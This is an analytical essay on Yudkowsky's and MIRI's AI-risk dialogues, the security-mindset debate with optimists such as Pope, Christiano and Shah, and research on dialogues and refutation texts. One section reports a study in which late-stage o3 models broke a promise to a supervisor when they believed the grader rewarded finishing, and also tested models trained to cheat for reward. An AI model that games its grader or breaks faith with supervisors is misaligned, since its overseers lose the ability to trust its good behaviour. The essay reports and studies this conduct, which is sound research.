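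Pope thought that machine learning was a strange field of its own. Engineers can swap neighboring layers of a neural network and lose little performance, but a programmer who salts a password after hashing it, instead of before, makes the salt nearly useless. Doubling the size of a network usually works fine, but a rocket with fuel tanks twice the size might explode.

These examples show that neural networks tolerate changes that aren't meant to cause trouble. Coral worries about a different danger, since her one-kilobyte program also handles practically every random input. Pope himself noted that ChatGPT stayed on track in the vast majority of ordinary conversations but failed quickly against a clever user.

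Pope's better argument was that in alignment there is usually no enemy. If a security measure blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers learn to use the other 1%, and soon it blocks almost nothing. But if a training method gives an AI good values 99% of the time, the training process won't search for the method's weak point and exploit it. Pope considered such a method very close to a full solution. Even so, if people used it to train a hundred powerful AIs, and the failures were independent, the chance that all of them turned out well would be only 37%.

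He accepted that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but thought it couldn't interfere with the earlier work of preventing it. In his view, researchers should try not to create hostile minds in the first place, so that they never have to outwit one. He knew that Yudkowsky agreed, and Coral says much the same when she tells designers never to run a search that will hurt them if it succeeds. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about how hard it is to avoid creating a hostile mind.

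Pope also joked about a parenting manual that taught security mindset. A commenter who lived with three small children recommended looking into childproofing, and pointed out that some teachers plan their examples carefully so that pupils can't infer the wrong rule. Another commenter stressed how often users had got chatbots to say things the chatbots' makers had forbidden. Somebody else thought the mindset biased people towards seeing danger, because people notice security only when it fails.

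None of these replies addresses Coral's most relevant point, that a search for rare failures needn't involve an enemy. Pope's argument is sound if training selects only for good behavior. But training selects for behavior that scores well, and the scoring can be wrong.

There is now some experimental evidence on this. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automatic, scores each attempt and training strengthens whatever scored well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether a model learns to do what its developers want or what it thinks the grader rewards. These usually coincide, so good behavior alone doesn't show which one the model learned.

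To separate them, the researchers gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented articles and papers in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained the other on documents with these preferences swapped. They used training because a model might disbelieve preferences stated in a prompt or suspect a test. They gave both copies a programming task that required breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The models came from two stages of a single training run for OpenAI's o3, which had included no safety training.

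| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model kept its promise nearly every time if it believed the grader valued honesty, and hardly ever if it believed the opposite. The same trend appeared on average across 14 programming tests when the opposite beliefs concerned only coding style, such as which of two equivalent loops to write. The model's preferences changed much less during training when the grader wasn't one of the two parties in conflict. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account, reports that the researchers also trained three models, one each to please the user, the grader and the leadership, and that the method correctly identified which was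 which on short programming tasks.

The researchers ran the test on two models that others had trained to cheat for reward. In one, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 points compared with the unmodified model. The other, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly, changed far less.

These results weaken Pope's argument about the 99%. A model whose goal is honesty and one whose goal is a good grade can both behave well in 99% of tests, and a developer who sees only the score can't tell them apart. Højmark and colleagues point out that more varied training may not help, since a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well there too. Coral's correction to Amber applies quite well here, because the training favors a model that exploits the grader's mistakes even though no enemy is involved.

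The results don't simply vindicate Yudkowsky, though. Pope had written that training a network on some objective almost never gives it the goal of maximizing that objective. Yudkowsky had also argued, in "AGI Ruin", that training an AI on a precise objective wouldn't make it keep pursuing that objective in new situations, but he drew much gloomier conclusions. The late o3 model paid more attention to its grader than Pope's statement suggests. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model valued a good grade for its own sake, or would have kept pursuing one in a very different setting. The researchers also tested models before any safety training, so the figures don't describe the version of o3 that people used.

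The experiment is a good example of the habit Coral recommends, whether or not the researchers had read the dialogues. A developer who sees a model keep its promises may assume that it cares about honesty. Højmark and colleagues treated this as an assumption to test, and found that it was probably false for the late model. They haven't found an equivalent of hashing the password, which would be a way to train an AI so that nobody needs to know why it behaves well.

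## What do experiments on written dialogues show?

Researchers have apparently never tested MIRI's dialogues. They have tested many thousands of people on other invented conversations and on texts that describe a mistake and then correct it. Most of these experiments measured how much people learned or whether they changed their minds, and one measured how writing a dialogue affected the writer.

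### Learning from somebody else's mistakes

In the closest experiment, Muller, Bewes and colleagues (*Saying the wrong thing*, 2008) randomly assigned first-year physics students at the University of Sydney to watch one of four videos about Newton's laws of motion. The students answered the same 26 multiple-choice questions before and after watching.

All four videos explained the same three examples, including a juggling ball. The first was a short lecture, and the second added interesting facts that weren't on the test. In the third, the lecturer also described common errors and explained what was wrong with them. In the fourth, a student made those errors in conversation with a tutor.

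| Video | Length | Includes the errors? | Average gain (out of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short lecture | 7:02 | No | 1.8 |
| Longer lecture | 11:22 | No | 2.4 |
| Lecture that corrects errors | 9:33 | Yes | 4.4 |
| Dialogue | 11:22 | Yes | 4.8 |

Students who watched the dialogue improved 0.83 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) more than those who watched the short lecture. This means the average dialogue viewer improved more than roughly 80% of the short-lecture group. The dialogue's advantage over the longer lecture, which took exactly the same time as the dialogue, was just under 0.6 standard deviations.

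These figures cover only 364 of the 678 students who took part. Muller and colleagues left out those who didn't finish, watched more than one video or rushed the test, among others. This left 86 to 95 students in each group, so no video seems to have driven away many more students than the others.

The lecture that corrected errors beat the short lecture by 0.79 marks. The dialogue, which added a second speaker, did only about a third of a mark better than that. With groups of this size, the true difference between this lecture and the dialogue could plausibly be anything from 0.9 marks in the lecture's favor to 1.6 in the dialogue's, so a modest advantage for dialogue is still possible.

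This result counts against Ben Pace's view that Amber is useful because readers learn by agreeing with her and then finding out why she is wrong. The Sydney dialogue gave viewers that chance. The student says that the juggler's hand gives the ball an upward force, which fades until gravity overcomes it. Nobody warns viewers that this is false, so they may well agree until the tutor asks how a hand can push a ball after letting go of it. Viewers of the lecture learned about as much, even though the lecturer called the same idea a misconception from the start and so gave them no chance to fall for it. Describing the error and explaining why it is wrong seems to matter more than who does so.

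Researchers have found a similar benefit in print. In a "refutation text", the writer mentions a common error, says it is false and explains the truth. Schroeder and Kucera (2022), in *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*, give the example of the peregrine falcon, which many people believe is on the United States list of endangered species, though the last subspecies came off it in 1999. They combined 44 comparisons involving 3,869 people and found that readers of refutation texts scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than people given the material in other ways. The average reader of a refutation text would therefore do better than about 66% of the comparison group.

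A larger analysis, *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (2025), also found a consistent advantage. None of the 26 features of the texts, readers and experiments it examined made the advantage noticeably larger or smaller.

Schroeder and Kucera explain the advantage with a theory that people never erase an old belief from memory. A correction works if it brings the old belief to mind together with a better one, and the better one outcompetes it. On this theory, somebody who never held the error should gain little from seeing it corrected. But corrections at least didn't hold back the strongest Sydney students, who gained slightly more from the videos that included errors. That difference could have been chance, and many of these students were already close to full marks.

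Coral's password lesson resembles these experiments fairly closely. Beginners do think of encrypting the password file, and specialists agree that hashing is better. Readers therefore probably learn more from Coral and Amber than from an explanation of hashing that never mentions encryption. But they would probably learn about as much from an essay that explained why encrypting the file fails, and the essay might be shorter.

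The comparison is much weaker for dialogues about AI. Muller and colleagues took the errors from published research on physics students' beliefs, based parts of the script on interviews with a real student, and had three experienced physics teachers criticize it. Yudkowsky chose his skeptics' errors himself. The Sydney students took a test with known answers, but nobody can yet mark a reader's answer to whether a trained AI will obey its makers. If a supposed misconception about AI turned out to be true, a dialogue that argued convincingly against it might teach readers something false just as effectively.

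Yudkowsky also wanted readers to learn a way of thinking from passwords and apply it to AI, but people can't always apply even a corrected fact in a new context. In the experiments in *Knowledge transfer in the context of refutation texts*, people read a correction and then another text that reminded them of the error. The error interfered less with their reading if they read the second text soon afterwards, but after a longer gap they couldn't apply what they had learned. Applying Coral's principle to an unfamiliar kind of system, perhaps years later, must be considerably harder.

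In Sydney, too, students with little previous physics still had a lot to learn after watching, with a median score of only 23% across all four videos. Muller and colleagues warn that a video of this kind can't solve the problem alone, and they expect students to need discussion as well.

Some experiments have used recordings of tutoring. According to Muller and colleagues, earlier research found that watching a tutor and pupil can teach as much as an ordinary lesson. *Solitary Discourse Is a Productive Activity* (Zavala and Kuhn, 2017) describes a more favorable result from a 2016 study by Chi, Kang and Yaghmourian. People learned more from watching a pupil struggle to correct errors with a tutor's help than from watching the tutor alone. This might be because the tutor left out the errors when alone, if that is what happened, and the same explanation would fit the Sydney experiment. Amber,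 in MIRI's dialogues, is rather like this pupil.

Zavala and Kuhn also cite research suggesting that people may learn little from watching a conversation unless they then do something with what they saw. If so, Daozaich may have learned more from trying to design a better login than from the dialogue.

### Changing people's minds

A reader can fully understand Coral and still think she is wrong about AI, so evidence about learning doesn't show whether dialogues persuade. Many studies have examined whether a persuader should mention the other side. According to *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*, in 1999 Daniel O'Keefe combined 107 studies with a total of 20,111 participants.

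O'Keefe found that, outside advertising, messages that raised and answered objections were more persuasive than one-sided messages, and people considered them more credible. Messages that raised objections without answering them were less persuasive than one-sided messages.

Choices like this one usually make only a small difference. Across 30 kinds of choice that persuaders face, including whether to mention the other side, the typical correlation with persuasiveness is about 0.10. At that size, someone who saw the better message would be more persuaded than someone who saw the worse one about 56% of the time. For nearly all these choices, results also vary so much that the better option on average could easily do worse the next time.

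So Yudkowsky was probably slightly more persuasive because he included an opponent's objections and had Coral answer them. If Davis had let Doomimir win, he might have converted more readers to pessimism, but his dialogues would have lost what readers most valued in them. The studies measure how many people a message persuades, and an unfair message can persuade many. They also compare answering objections with ignoring them, whereas Yudkowsky's critics wanted him to answer better objections.

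Experiments on straw men are closer to that complaint. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026) describes a 2009 study in which Bizer, Kozak and Holterman asked people to choose between two invented candidates for public office. In some versions, one candidate's statement contained a straw man. Over the whole sample, the straw man made no difference.

But the straw man did help the candidate when participants believed the election was in a distant state. It had no effect when they believed the election was in their own. It also worked better on people who like to make up their minds quickly. Bizer and colleagues concluded that straw men appeal to people who aren't reading carefully.

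If that is right, a caricature is unlikely to persuade LessWrong members who already care about AI and will happily spend an hour on a dialogue. It might do more to persuade casual readers who don't think superintelligence concerns them. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which was written for the public, has more such readers than the forum does, though people who buy it presumably have some interest in the subject.

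Younis reports that in other experiments, Schumann and colleagues found that people agreed less with speakers who used straw men than with speakers who made comparable fair arguments. In one of their French-language experiments, people found a straw man less acceptable when the speaker introduced it with *puisque* ("since"), perhaps because the word prompted them to check whether the opponent had really said that.

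Younis's own experiments used short written dialogues about charities. One speaker gave two arguments for donating to the first charity. The other speaker restated those arguments fairly, distorted them or didn't mention them, and then gave an argument for the second charity. This argument was the same in all three versions. Younis recruited 200 people for each of three experiments, and each person read six dialogues. The table shows his estimates of the average ratings for the second speaker, on scales from 1 to 7. In the last column, 7 means definitely choosing the second speaker's charity.

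| What the second speaker did | Trustworthy | Reasonable | Persuasive | Choice of charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restated the arguments fairly | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Didn't mention them | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Distorted them | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 3.7 |

Readers considered a speaker who distorted opposing arguments less trustworthy and, more clearly, less reasonable. But the distortion had no detectable effect on which charity they preferred. Younis thinks readers may have judged the speaker's conduct separately from the case for the charity, a separation he regards as quite sensible. Restating the opposing arguments fairly was no better than leaving them out, possibly because the speaker never refuted them.

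The readers of these charity dialogues could see the original arguments. In a preliminary test, 81 people rated the distorted versions at 2.5 out of 7 for accuracy and the fair ones at 4.9. Most readers of Yudkowsky's dialogues can't make this comparison, because they see only the skeptic he wrote. People who knew Cotra's report could tell that the imaginary Open Philanthropy had left out her answer to the main objection, but a newcomer would probably have missed the omission.

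Any loss of trust is therefore likely to be greatest among well-informed readers, and many of the strongest complaints about the dialogues did come from people who knew a better version of the skeptic's case. Younis couldn't test whether a distortion persuades people who don't notice it. Most newcomers wouldn't notice it, and a straw man could be most persuasive to such readers.

A foolish skeptic might also harm the skeptical side without any help from the expert. *The psychology of paradoxical thinking* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people who read exaggerated arguments for prostitution tended to become less favorable towards it. Trapaucius's reasons for expecting AI to obey its makers are so silly that readers might likewise become less inclined to believe it will. But the study covered one very different subject, on which many people already have strong moral views, so this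 is only a guess.

### Writing a dialogue

Writing a dialogue might also change the author's mind, or at least improve the author's grasp of the other side. Zavala and Kuhn tested this with 60 undergraduates. All of them read about a city's problems, such as crime and unemployment, and about what two candidates for mayor promised to do. Half wrote an essay on the candidates' merits. The others wrote an argument between two television commentators who supported different candidates. Everyone then wrote a short television speech for their preferred candidate.

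The dialogues contained more ideas than the essays (9.3 on average, compared with 6.7), and their writers compared the candidates more thoroughly. Writers brought several issues together to compare the two platforms in 25 of the 30 dialogues, but in only 9 of the 30 essays.

The speeches that followed were about equally long in both groups, but the students who had written dialogues mentioned more of the city's problems (2.1 against 1.2) and more of the candidates' proposals (3.5 against 2.3). Only 20% of the dialogue writers made an unsupported claim, compared with 60% of the essay writers. One essay writer praised a candidate mainly for being reliable, bright and determined. A dialogue writer who backed the same candidate argued that paying teachers more would do more good than the rival candidate's plan to revise the curriculum.

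Zavala and Kuhn also report that the dialogue writers had about 40 times the odds of criticizing a candidate's position. The figure is so large partly because it compares criticisms with unsupported claims, which the dialogue writers hardly ever made. The simple averages give a better idea of the benefit.

Finally, the students read two historians' conflicting accounts of an invented war and explained why the accounts differed. Eight of the 30 essay writers, but none of the dialogue writers, mostly treated historical knowledge as a set of certain facts, so that if the accounts conflicted, one of them was wrong or incomplete. Zavala and Kuhn hadn't tested the students beforehand, so they couldn't be sure that writing a dialogue had changed anybody's view. They suggest that writing one reminded students, perhaps only briefly, that both sides of a dispute can have reasonable support.

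These results are encouraging for people who write dialogues, but the students had instructions that Yudkowsky usually doesn't follow. Zavala and Kuhn told them that Chuck and Doug were both experts and "evenly matched", and asked for the best-argued debate they could write, so a student who made Doug a fool would have failed at the task. Zavala and Kuhn also gave the students both candidates' proposals, whereas Yudkowsky has to think up the skeptic's case himself. Davis's dialogues between Simplicia and Doomimir are closer to what the students wrote.

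Zavala and Kuhn didn't ask anybody to write an uneven dialogue, so their experiment can't show whether writing one has the same benefits. It may have fewer, because an author who expects the skeptic to lose has less reason to look for good arguments on that side. The students also spent less than an hour on the subject and were new to it, so they had much less to unlearn than Yudkowsky, who had been defending his views for many years before he invented Coral.

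The evidence for arguing with real people is better. *Argumentative Reasoning*, a December 2025 review, reports that dialogue-based training improves the essays of middle and high school students, who otherwise tend to focus on the side they favor and overlook its weaknesses. In one multi-year program, students who argued with classmates later wrote better essays than students who had spent the time on class discussion and essay writing. Zavala and Kuhn don't consider an invented dialogue a satisfactory substitute for arguing with a real person. Unlike Chuck or Doug, a classmate can raise an objection the writer has never thought of.

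## Did the authors think they had answered objections they never met?

An author who never hears a better objection than the ones he wrote may come to believe that his expert character has answered everything the other side could say. Some of Yudkowsky's critics suspect that this happened to him. An argument's absence from a dialogue doesn't prove it, because authors also leave arguments out when they lack space, are writing for beginners, or have answered the point elsewhere.

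The suspicion would be justified if Yudkowsky treated a question as settled, used a dialogue as his main reply to people who disagreed, and left out a stronger objection that somebody had already made. It would not be justified if he still thought the question was open and the dialogue was only a contribution to it, or if he had replied to the stronger objection in an essay or a debate. "On Fleshling Safety" is the best case to examine because he wrote it after many years of argument and explained whom he was answering.

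### Why Trapaucius expects obedience

Trapaucius believes that whoever makes a thing decides what it is for, so a mind that learns its creator's wishes has learned what it ought to do. He adds that a creature whose creator regrets making it is a mistake, and ought to correct the mistake by ceasing to exist. Klurl answers that both arguments assume the creature will adopt its creator's purposes, when it might not care what its creator wanted.

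Trapaucius then says he expects natural selection to prefer a mind that wants what its creator wants. That design is simpler, since such a mind has to keep track of only one set of purposes. He saw fleshling children sometimes disobey their parents, but he puts this down to error, because fleshlings can't multiply large numbers either. Klurl objects that korrigibility seems simple only to robots. They have a short word for it because each of them contains kilobytes of code and data that make it work, but evolution had no such code to start from.

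Klurl's best evidence comes from real biology. Foxes would do better as a group if they bred less when rabbits were scarce, and Trapaucius guesses that evolution would make them do so, as some biologists once did. But a fox that holds back leaves fewer cubs than one that doesn't, so restraint tends to die out. Klurl mentions an experiment in which researchers kept selecting the groups that grew most slowly, which ought to have favored restraint. One result was that the animals ate each other's young. (The real experiment, in the 1970s, used flour beetles.) Klurl concludes that people who predict what an unfamiliar process will produce shouldn't start from the result they would like.

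Trapaucius first expects the fleshlings to give him half their precious metals, then two-thirds, then three-quarters, then nine-tenths. He finally imagines them making him dictator forever, though his arguments have not improved.

Yudkowsky complained in a comment that the effective altruists he was writing for didn't see that training leaves an AI's motives underspecified. He reported that they say training gives the AI a reason to want the right things, and that gradient descent doesn't pick an AI at random. Klurl has a good answer to anyone who thinks it is enough to say that training isn't random. A program that strings letters together using the three-letter patterns common in Shakespeare is far from random, but it still wouldn't produce one of the plays in the lifetime of the universe.

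Yudkowsky named and quoted nobody, so readers can't check how many people argue this way. Neither of the two people who replied to him said they argue this way. One joked that the story underspecified Yudkowsky's motives for writing it. The other reversed the argument, imagining somebody who says that training an AI on long tasks gives it a reason to develop the coherent goals Yudkowsky fears.

### What optimists say about real AI

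Another commenter thought that Yudkowsky had answered the wrong argument, namely that obedience comes naturally to every mind. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 a month before the story, and according to this commenter, people who consider it fairly corrigible believe that a language model picks up the concept of following instructions from the human writing it learns to predict, and that Anthropic's later training gets the model to act on that concept. They expect this to carry over to new situations well enough to be useful, even if nobody can predict how the model will react to every change of wording. They also hope that such models can help people through a period of very rapid AI progress, though they know that later systems will work differently.

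The commenter illustrated this with an exchange from the story. When Klurl says that many rules besides korrigibility would fit what Trapaucius saw, Trapaucius retorts that planets might then be following a million rules other than gravity, and ought to fly off into space. Klurl replies that planets follow one exact rule. The commenter pointed out that Newton's rule isn't exact, since Einstein's theory fits better, but it was good enough for landing on the Moon. At the speeds Apollo flew, the two theories differ by about one part in a billion, or half a meter over the whole distance. People can safely rely on a theory that is only approximately right, so perhaps they can also rely on an AI that is only approximately obedient.

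The commenter called the analogy facile and expected that Klurl could answer it, but complained that the story doesn't: "Maybe that's totally delusional, but why is it delusional?" The commenter thought Yudkowsky had come closer with an earlier analogy of the AI as an alien actress.

One reply was another story, in which a language model begins as a perfect imitation of people and each round of training slightly suppresses whatever led to a wrong answer. After many rounds, the model is no longer much like a person, although it still gives the answers its trainers want. This is a serious argument against the optimists, because an AI that starts with human concepts need not keep human motives. Klurl has no reason to make this argument, because Trapaucius never claims that the fleshlings learned obedience from robots.

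Others have defended the optimists' position at more length. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that the goal should be an AI that follows instructions safely, and that this leaves much more room for error than building one that can be trusted to pursue its own long-term goals. The most important requirement is that the AI rejects any option that involves going rogue. Similarly, a bank can employ a cashier with strange opinions about how to run the world, as long as she won't steal.

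A reader of "On Fleshling Safety" pointed out that Trapaucius would be slightly right, though disappointed, because even the fleshlings would probably obey a little. If a robot proved that it had created humanity and asked for a tenth of the iridium, the reader expected people to hand over some of it, and a few to volunteer to have their values edited.

AI developers also do far more to shape their systems than Trapaucius did to shape the fleshlings. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to breeding animals, because breeders choose the environment much as developers choose the training text. Paul Christiano had made the same comparison in 2022. He thought humans bred for friendliness and corrigibility would quite likely show both traits across the present range of human behavior. If the smartest of the friendly ones carefully ran the breeding program,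 he thought it might not break down until it had produced people far more capable than anyone now alive.

The story also includes a kind of successful breeding. The robots are korrigible because their parents deliberately made them so, and Klurl says nobody has done such precise work on the fleshlings. An AI company falls somewhere between Trapaucius and a robot parent, because it shapes its system on purpose but can't write the code for obedience or inspect every circuit. So a reader can accept everything Klurl says about the fleshlings and still disagree with Yudkowsky about Claude.

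| | Trapaucius | The optimists |
|---|---|---|
| Source of obedience | It is natural to any mind | Developers train for it |
| What shaped the mind | Evolution, with nobody in charge | Human writing, then training that developers choose |
| Evidence | Children sometimes obey their parents | Models usually follow instructions |
| Obedience needed | Most of the iridium, and new values on request | Enough to be useful and not go rogue |

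Trapaucius therefore represents these optimists badly, although he shares their weakness of inferring motives from behavior. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues, in which a model kept or broke a promise depending on what it believed about its grader, shows why that is risky. Klurl could have won against a better opponent, and readers would have learned more about real AI from that argument.

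### Dialogues as answers

Readers have sometimes used the dialogues to answer objections, as Vaniver, a LessWrong member, did in 2018 by linking to the security-mindset dialogue. That can be a good reply to somebody who wonders why ordinary testing isn't enough, because Coral explains this in the dialogue. It would be a poor reply to somebody like John Maxwell, who had read the dialogue and disputed parts of it. Either way, one reader's link isn't evidence of what Yudkowsky believed.

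The game that tristanm played under MIRI's first dialogue is more worrying, because he dismissed the defense of requiring special characters in passwords while admitting that he had no idea whether there were good arguments for it. Maxwell offered some in the same discussion, saying that the rule is aimed at people who would otherwise choose "password", and that programmers generally want to finish a feature and perhaps avoid blame. Both are ordinary reasons why a competent programmer might write the rule, and predicting the objection had not helped tristanm answer it.

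The commenter tristanm had seen similar objections to *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky's 2017 book about when to trust one's own judgment over that of experts. Some readers disliked how Yudkowsky left details out of his accounts of conversations with people such as start-up founders. tristanm thought these details were basically irrelevant because the conversations only illustrated a type of reasoning. But a reader who wants to know whether real founders reason like that needs to know what else the founders said. Another member replied that the people tristanm was describing would predictably read his comment and not understand it. Neither of them wrote the dialogues, though, and Yudkowsky didn't join the discussion.

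### Real opponents in 2021

Yudkowsky's characters are often more modest than these readers. Coral calls her first explanation a partial answer, and Klurl offers "love", "imitation" and "respect" as one hypothetical possibility among a billion. But Yudkowsky's comment about whether the effective altruists could be "rescued" suggests that he regarded the main question as closed, since people don't usually talk that way about a question they consider open.

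However, Yudkowsky had also debated real opponents at length. In late 2021, he discussed AI risk with Christiano, Rohin Shah and another AI safety researcher, Richard Ngo, and MIRI published the discussions. The last one, between Shah and Yudkowsky, began with a summary of the Ngo debate that Shah had drafted for his newsletter. Shah had sent it to Yudkowsky and Ngo to check that he wasn't misrepresenting them.

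Yudkowsky and Ngo both asked for changes to Shah's account of their debate. Yudkowsky told people to stop calling things his "main argument" unless he had done so himself. He had "customized" these answers for Ngo and would have emphasized other points in response to different questions. Ngo disowned a line implying that people wouldn't use limited AI systems to destroy the world, since he thought plenty of them would. Shah knew the subject well and had the whole debate in front of him but still got some of it wrong, and a fictional character like Trapaucius has no real counterpart who can ask for corrections.

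Real opponents also remember what Yudkowsky has said. He called one of Ngo's ideas, that fairly limited AI systems might do better alignment research than people, "just not plausible". Shah quoted a sentence of Yudkowsky's from the debate that had placed the idea among the more plausible miracles one could hope for, though Shah conceded that a plausible miracle is still a miracle.

Ngo had a different complaint, about Yudkowsky's heavy reliance on consequentialism, which here means choosing plans by working out what they would lead to. He wasn't sure the idea was precise enough to predict anything, and compared it to the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity. He asked for a successful prediction made in advance. Yudkowsky answered that Ngo was confusing two kinds of theory. Newton's theory of gravity gained support by predicting where astronomers would find Neptune, but people's trust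 in probability theory doesn't rest on a prediction of that kind. He thought Ngo had been brought up to apply one standard to all ideas.

Ngo said that Yudkowsky was still attributing too much modesty to him, and asked him to "assume I'm at least making a more interesting error than that". Tristanm had described Yudkowsky's critics in almost the same way four years earlier, but Ngo, unlike those critics, could dispute the description.

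Shah's own objections were much better than Trapaucius's. He agreed that an AI able to make plans that change the world would be frightening, but suggested that it could help if the AI only wrote plans and people decided whether to carry them out. Yudkowsky thought this would hardly help, because the plan itself could be dangerous. Shah replied that the plan would have to be so complicated that people didn't realize where it led. He added that the precaution might fail against a very intelligent AI but still be enough if people could use a less intelligent one to prevent anyone from building something worse. He also saw a real chance that an AI's planning would end up "aimed" at a good enough goal without much effort.

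Yudkowsky had met an optimist very unlike Trapaucius four years before he wrote "On Fleshling Safety", so he can't have believed that all optimists argued like the robot. The fairer criticism is that he knew of better arguments and left them out. But Shah's objection wasn't quite the one that the later commenter described. Much of the optimists' confidence comes from watching systems like ChatGPT follow instructions, and ChatGPT came out a year after these emails. Yudkowsky has since argued with Quintin Pope, partly about whether AIs learn the same concepts as people, which is closer to the commenter's objection.

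He also published the forecasting dialogue less than four weeks after Shah's first email, so he evidently didn't invent its Open Philanthropy character for lack of real opponents.

### Two ways of thinking about the future

After the debates ended, MIRI invited questions in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022). One reader, apparently Vaniver, asked why Yudkowsky seemed to speak from a single coherent picture of the world, while other people often seemed to say things that were merely not absurd.

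Christiano answered that he had a complete picture too, but one made up of probabilities. He was somewhat skeptical of Yudkowsky's way of thinking about the future and felt that Yudkowsky was "overselling" it. Shah saw no reason to always have one main expectation about something as complicated and uncertain as the future. He thought a perfect reasoner would keep many hypotheses and adjust their probabilities, and he tried to approximate that.

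Soares defended Yudkowsky's side with an example about numbers. People can imagine an even number and an odd number, so they may carelessly suppose they can imagine a number that is both. They would discover the mistake if they had to name it. Soares thought almost nobody with hopes for advanced AI visibly tried to describe one good future in enough detail to check that its parts fit together. He strongly encouraged Shah to write his out for Yudkowsky, which he would have had little reason to do if he thought MIRI had already heard the best case for optimism.

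Yudkowsky had been harsher in the debate itself. He suggested that optimists talk in abstractions so that they never notice a contradiction. In his account, they imagine their AI handing over recipes for nanotechnology when asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. He said that only MIRI gave concrete examples. Shah later pointed out that he had discussed a concrete proposal, in which AIs debate each other in ordinary language. He said it had ended up as a "stupidly inefficient" version because Yudkowsky wanted so much detail.

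Christiano guessed that these arguments seldom get anywhere because Yudkowsky believes in strong regularities that should hold in any future. When somebody describes a hopeful future, Yudkowsky thinks it breaks a rule, while the other person thinks it is unlikely only because every detailed scenario is. Neither can persuade the other by adding more detail. An author who writes a dialogue never has this problem, because he decides which rules hold in his invented world and can make the expert right about them.

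### The missing reply about breeding

MIRI was slower to answer Christiano's comparison with breeding. After *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, a LessWrong member, apparently Zack M. Davis, quoted the comparison and asked for MIRI's response. Yudkowsky had called the post it came from a solid contribution, but the member found no reply in the online material for the chapter on evolution. A MIRI employee who wasn't a technical researcher gave his own answer and guessed that Yudkowsky and Soares would be lukewarm about it.

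He answered with the example of tigers, whose bright orange fur hides them in the jungle because their prey can't easily tell orange from green. Evolution selected for fur that fools deer, and nothing prevented that fur from being obvious to people. He expected training to shape AI in the same way, improving whatever developers know how to test and leaving everything else free to vary. Even breeders, who start with a familiar animal, couldn't get the pugs they wanted without the breathing problems.

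He had earlier compared the tests to a few lines on a page and the AI to a shape that has to fit them. Many strange shapes fit just as well as the simple one the developers had in mind. Davis objected that the strange shapes are much less likely, because neural networks favor simple solutions. He cited experiments in which separate training runs produced surprisingly similar networks. In one, researchers could gradually change one trained network into another without its performance collapsing. In another, one network could use the internal representations that a different network had learned.

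A second MIRI employee replied that the simplest solution might still not be what the developers wanted, because their data could contain patterns they hadn't noticed. Davis agreed this could happen but said it was a different problem from having countless shapes to choose from. If so, MIRI should explain that nobody knows how to choose the right data, and stop suggesting that training could produce almost anything.

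Davis thought it quite probable that everyone would die, and he had given $1,000 to MIRI and the book to two mathematics professors. But he thought a bad argument for a true conclusion was still bad. His example was the argument that all squares are quadrilaterals and all rectangles are quadrilaterals, so all squares are rectangles. Every statement in it is true, but the last doesn't follow from the others.

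Yudkowsky had given a better argument in "AGI Ruin", as Davis acknowledged. People who rate an AI's answers make systematic mistakes, so an AI that learns the simplest rule behind their ratings will learn the mistakes as well. This argument accepts the optimists' premise that training favors simple solutions, and explains why the simplest one might be dangerous. Klurl doesn't use it. He avoids the fault that Davis found in the comparison with shapes, because he says that one has to weigh the possibilities and not just count them. But he is talking about evolution, and never discusses what a neural network would favor.

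Yudkowsky had published a better, more relevant reply to the optimists three years before "On Fleshling Safety", so it is hard to argue that he mistook Klurl's victory in the story for a complete answer. Readers who know only the story can make that mistake much more easily.

### Not enough time

When Maxwell complained that Yudkowsky had missed objections, he was in effect accusing him of assuming that the ones he could see were all there were. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described this as a common habit, in which people build a confident story from the information they have and don't notice what is missing. Writing dialogues may well encourage the habit, but the 2021 debates must have done something to correct it, because Yudkowsky couldn't choose what Ngo and Shah would say.

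His defenders answer that nobody has time for every critic. Bensinger made the same point when he argued about which objections are obvious. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he didn't have time to write the series of essays needed to explain the difference between Newton's theory and probability theory properly. The second MIRI employee said that he had mostly reached diminishing returns on improving his own understanding, and that his time was better spent on policymakers and the public. He thought somebody on the Internet would have a sophisticated criticism of his case however solid he made it.

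Davis asked the employee whether he had looked at a standard deep learning textbook before deciding that. The employee replied that he learned better by doing, had tried some machine learning himself, and had later helped teach courses on alignment. He said he would need a while to digest Davis's argument, but he continued the discussion and offered to arrange a call. This is a reasonable way to treat a good critic when time is short, and it doesn't suggest that he thought he had already heard every objection.

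Lack of time is a weaker excuse for omissions from such a long story. Yudkowsky could have replaced one of Trapaucius's demands for more iridium with a claim to have spent years rewarding the fleshlings for following instructions. Klurl would have needed a new answer, and the effective altruists Yudkowsky hoped to reach would have been more likely to recognize their own argument.
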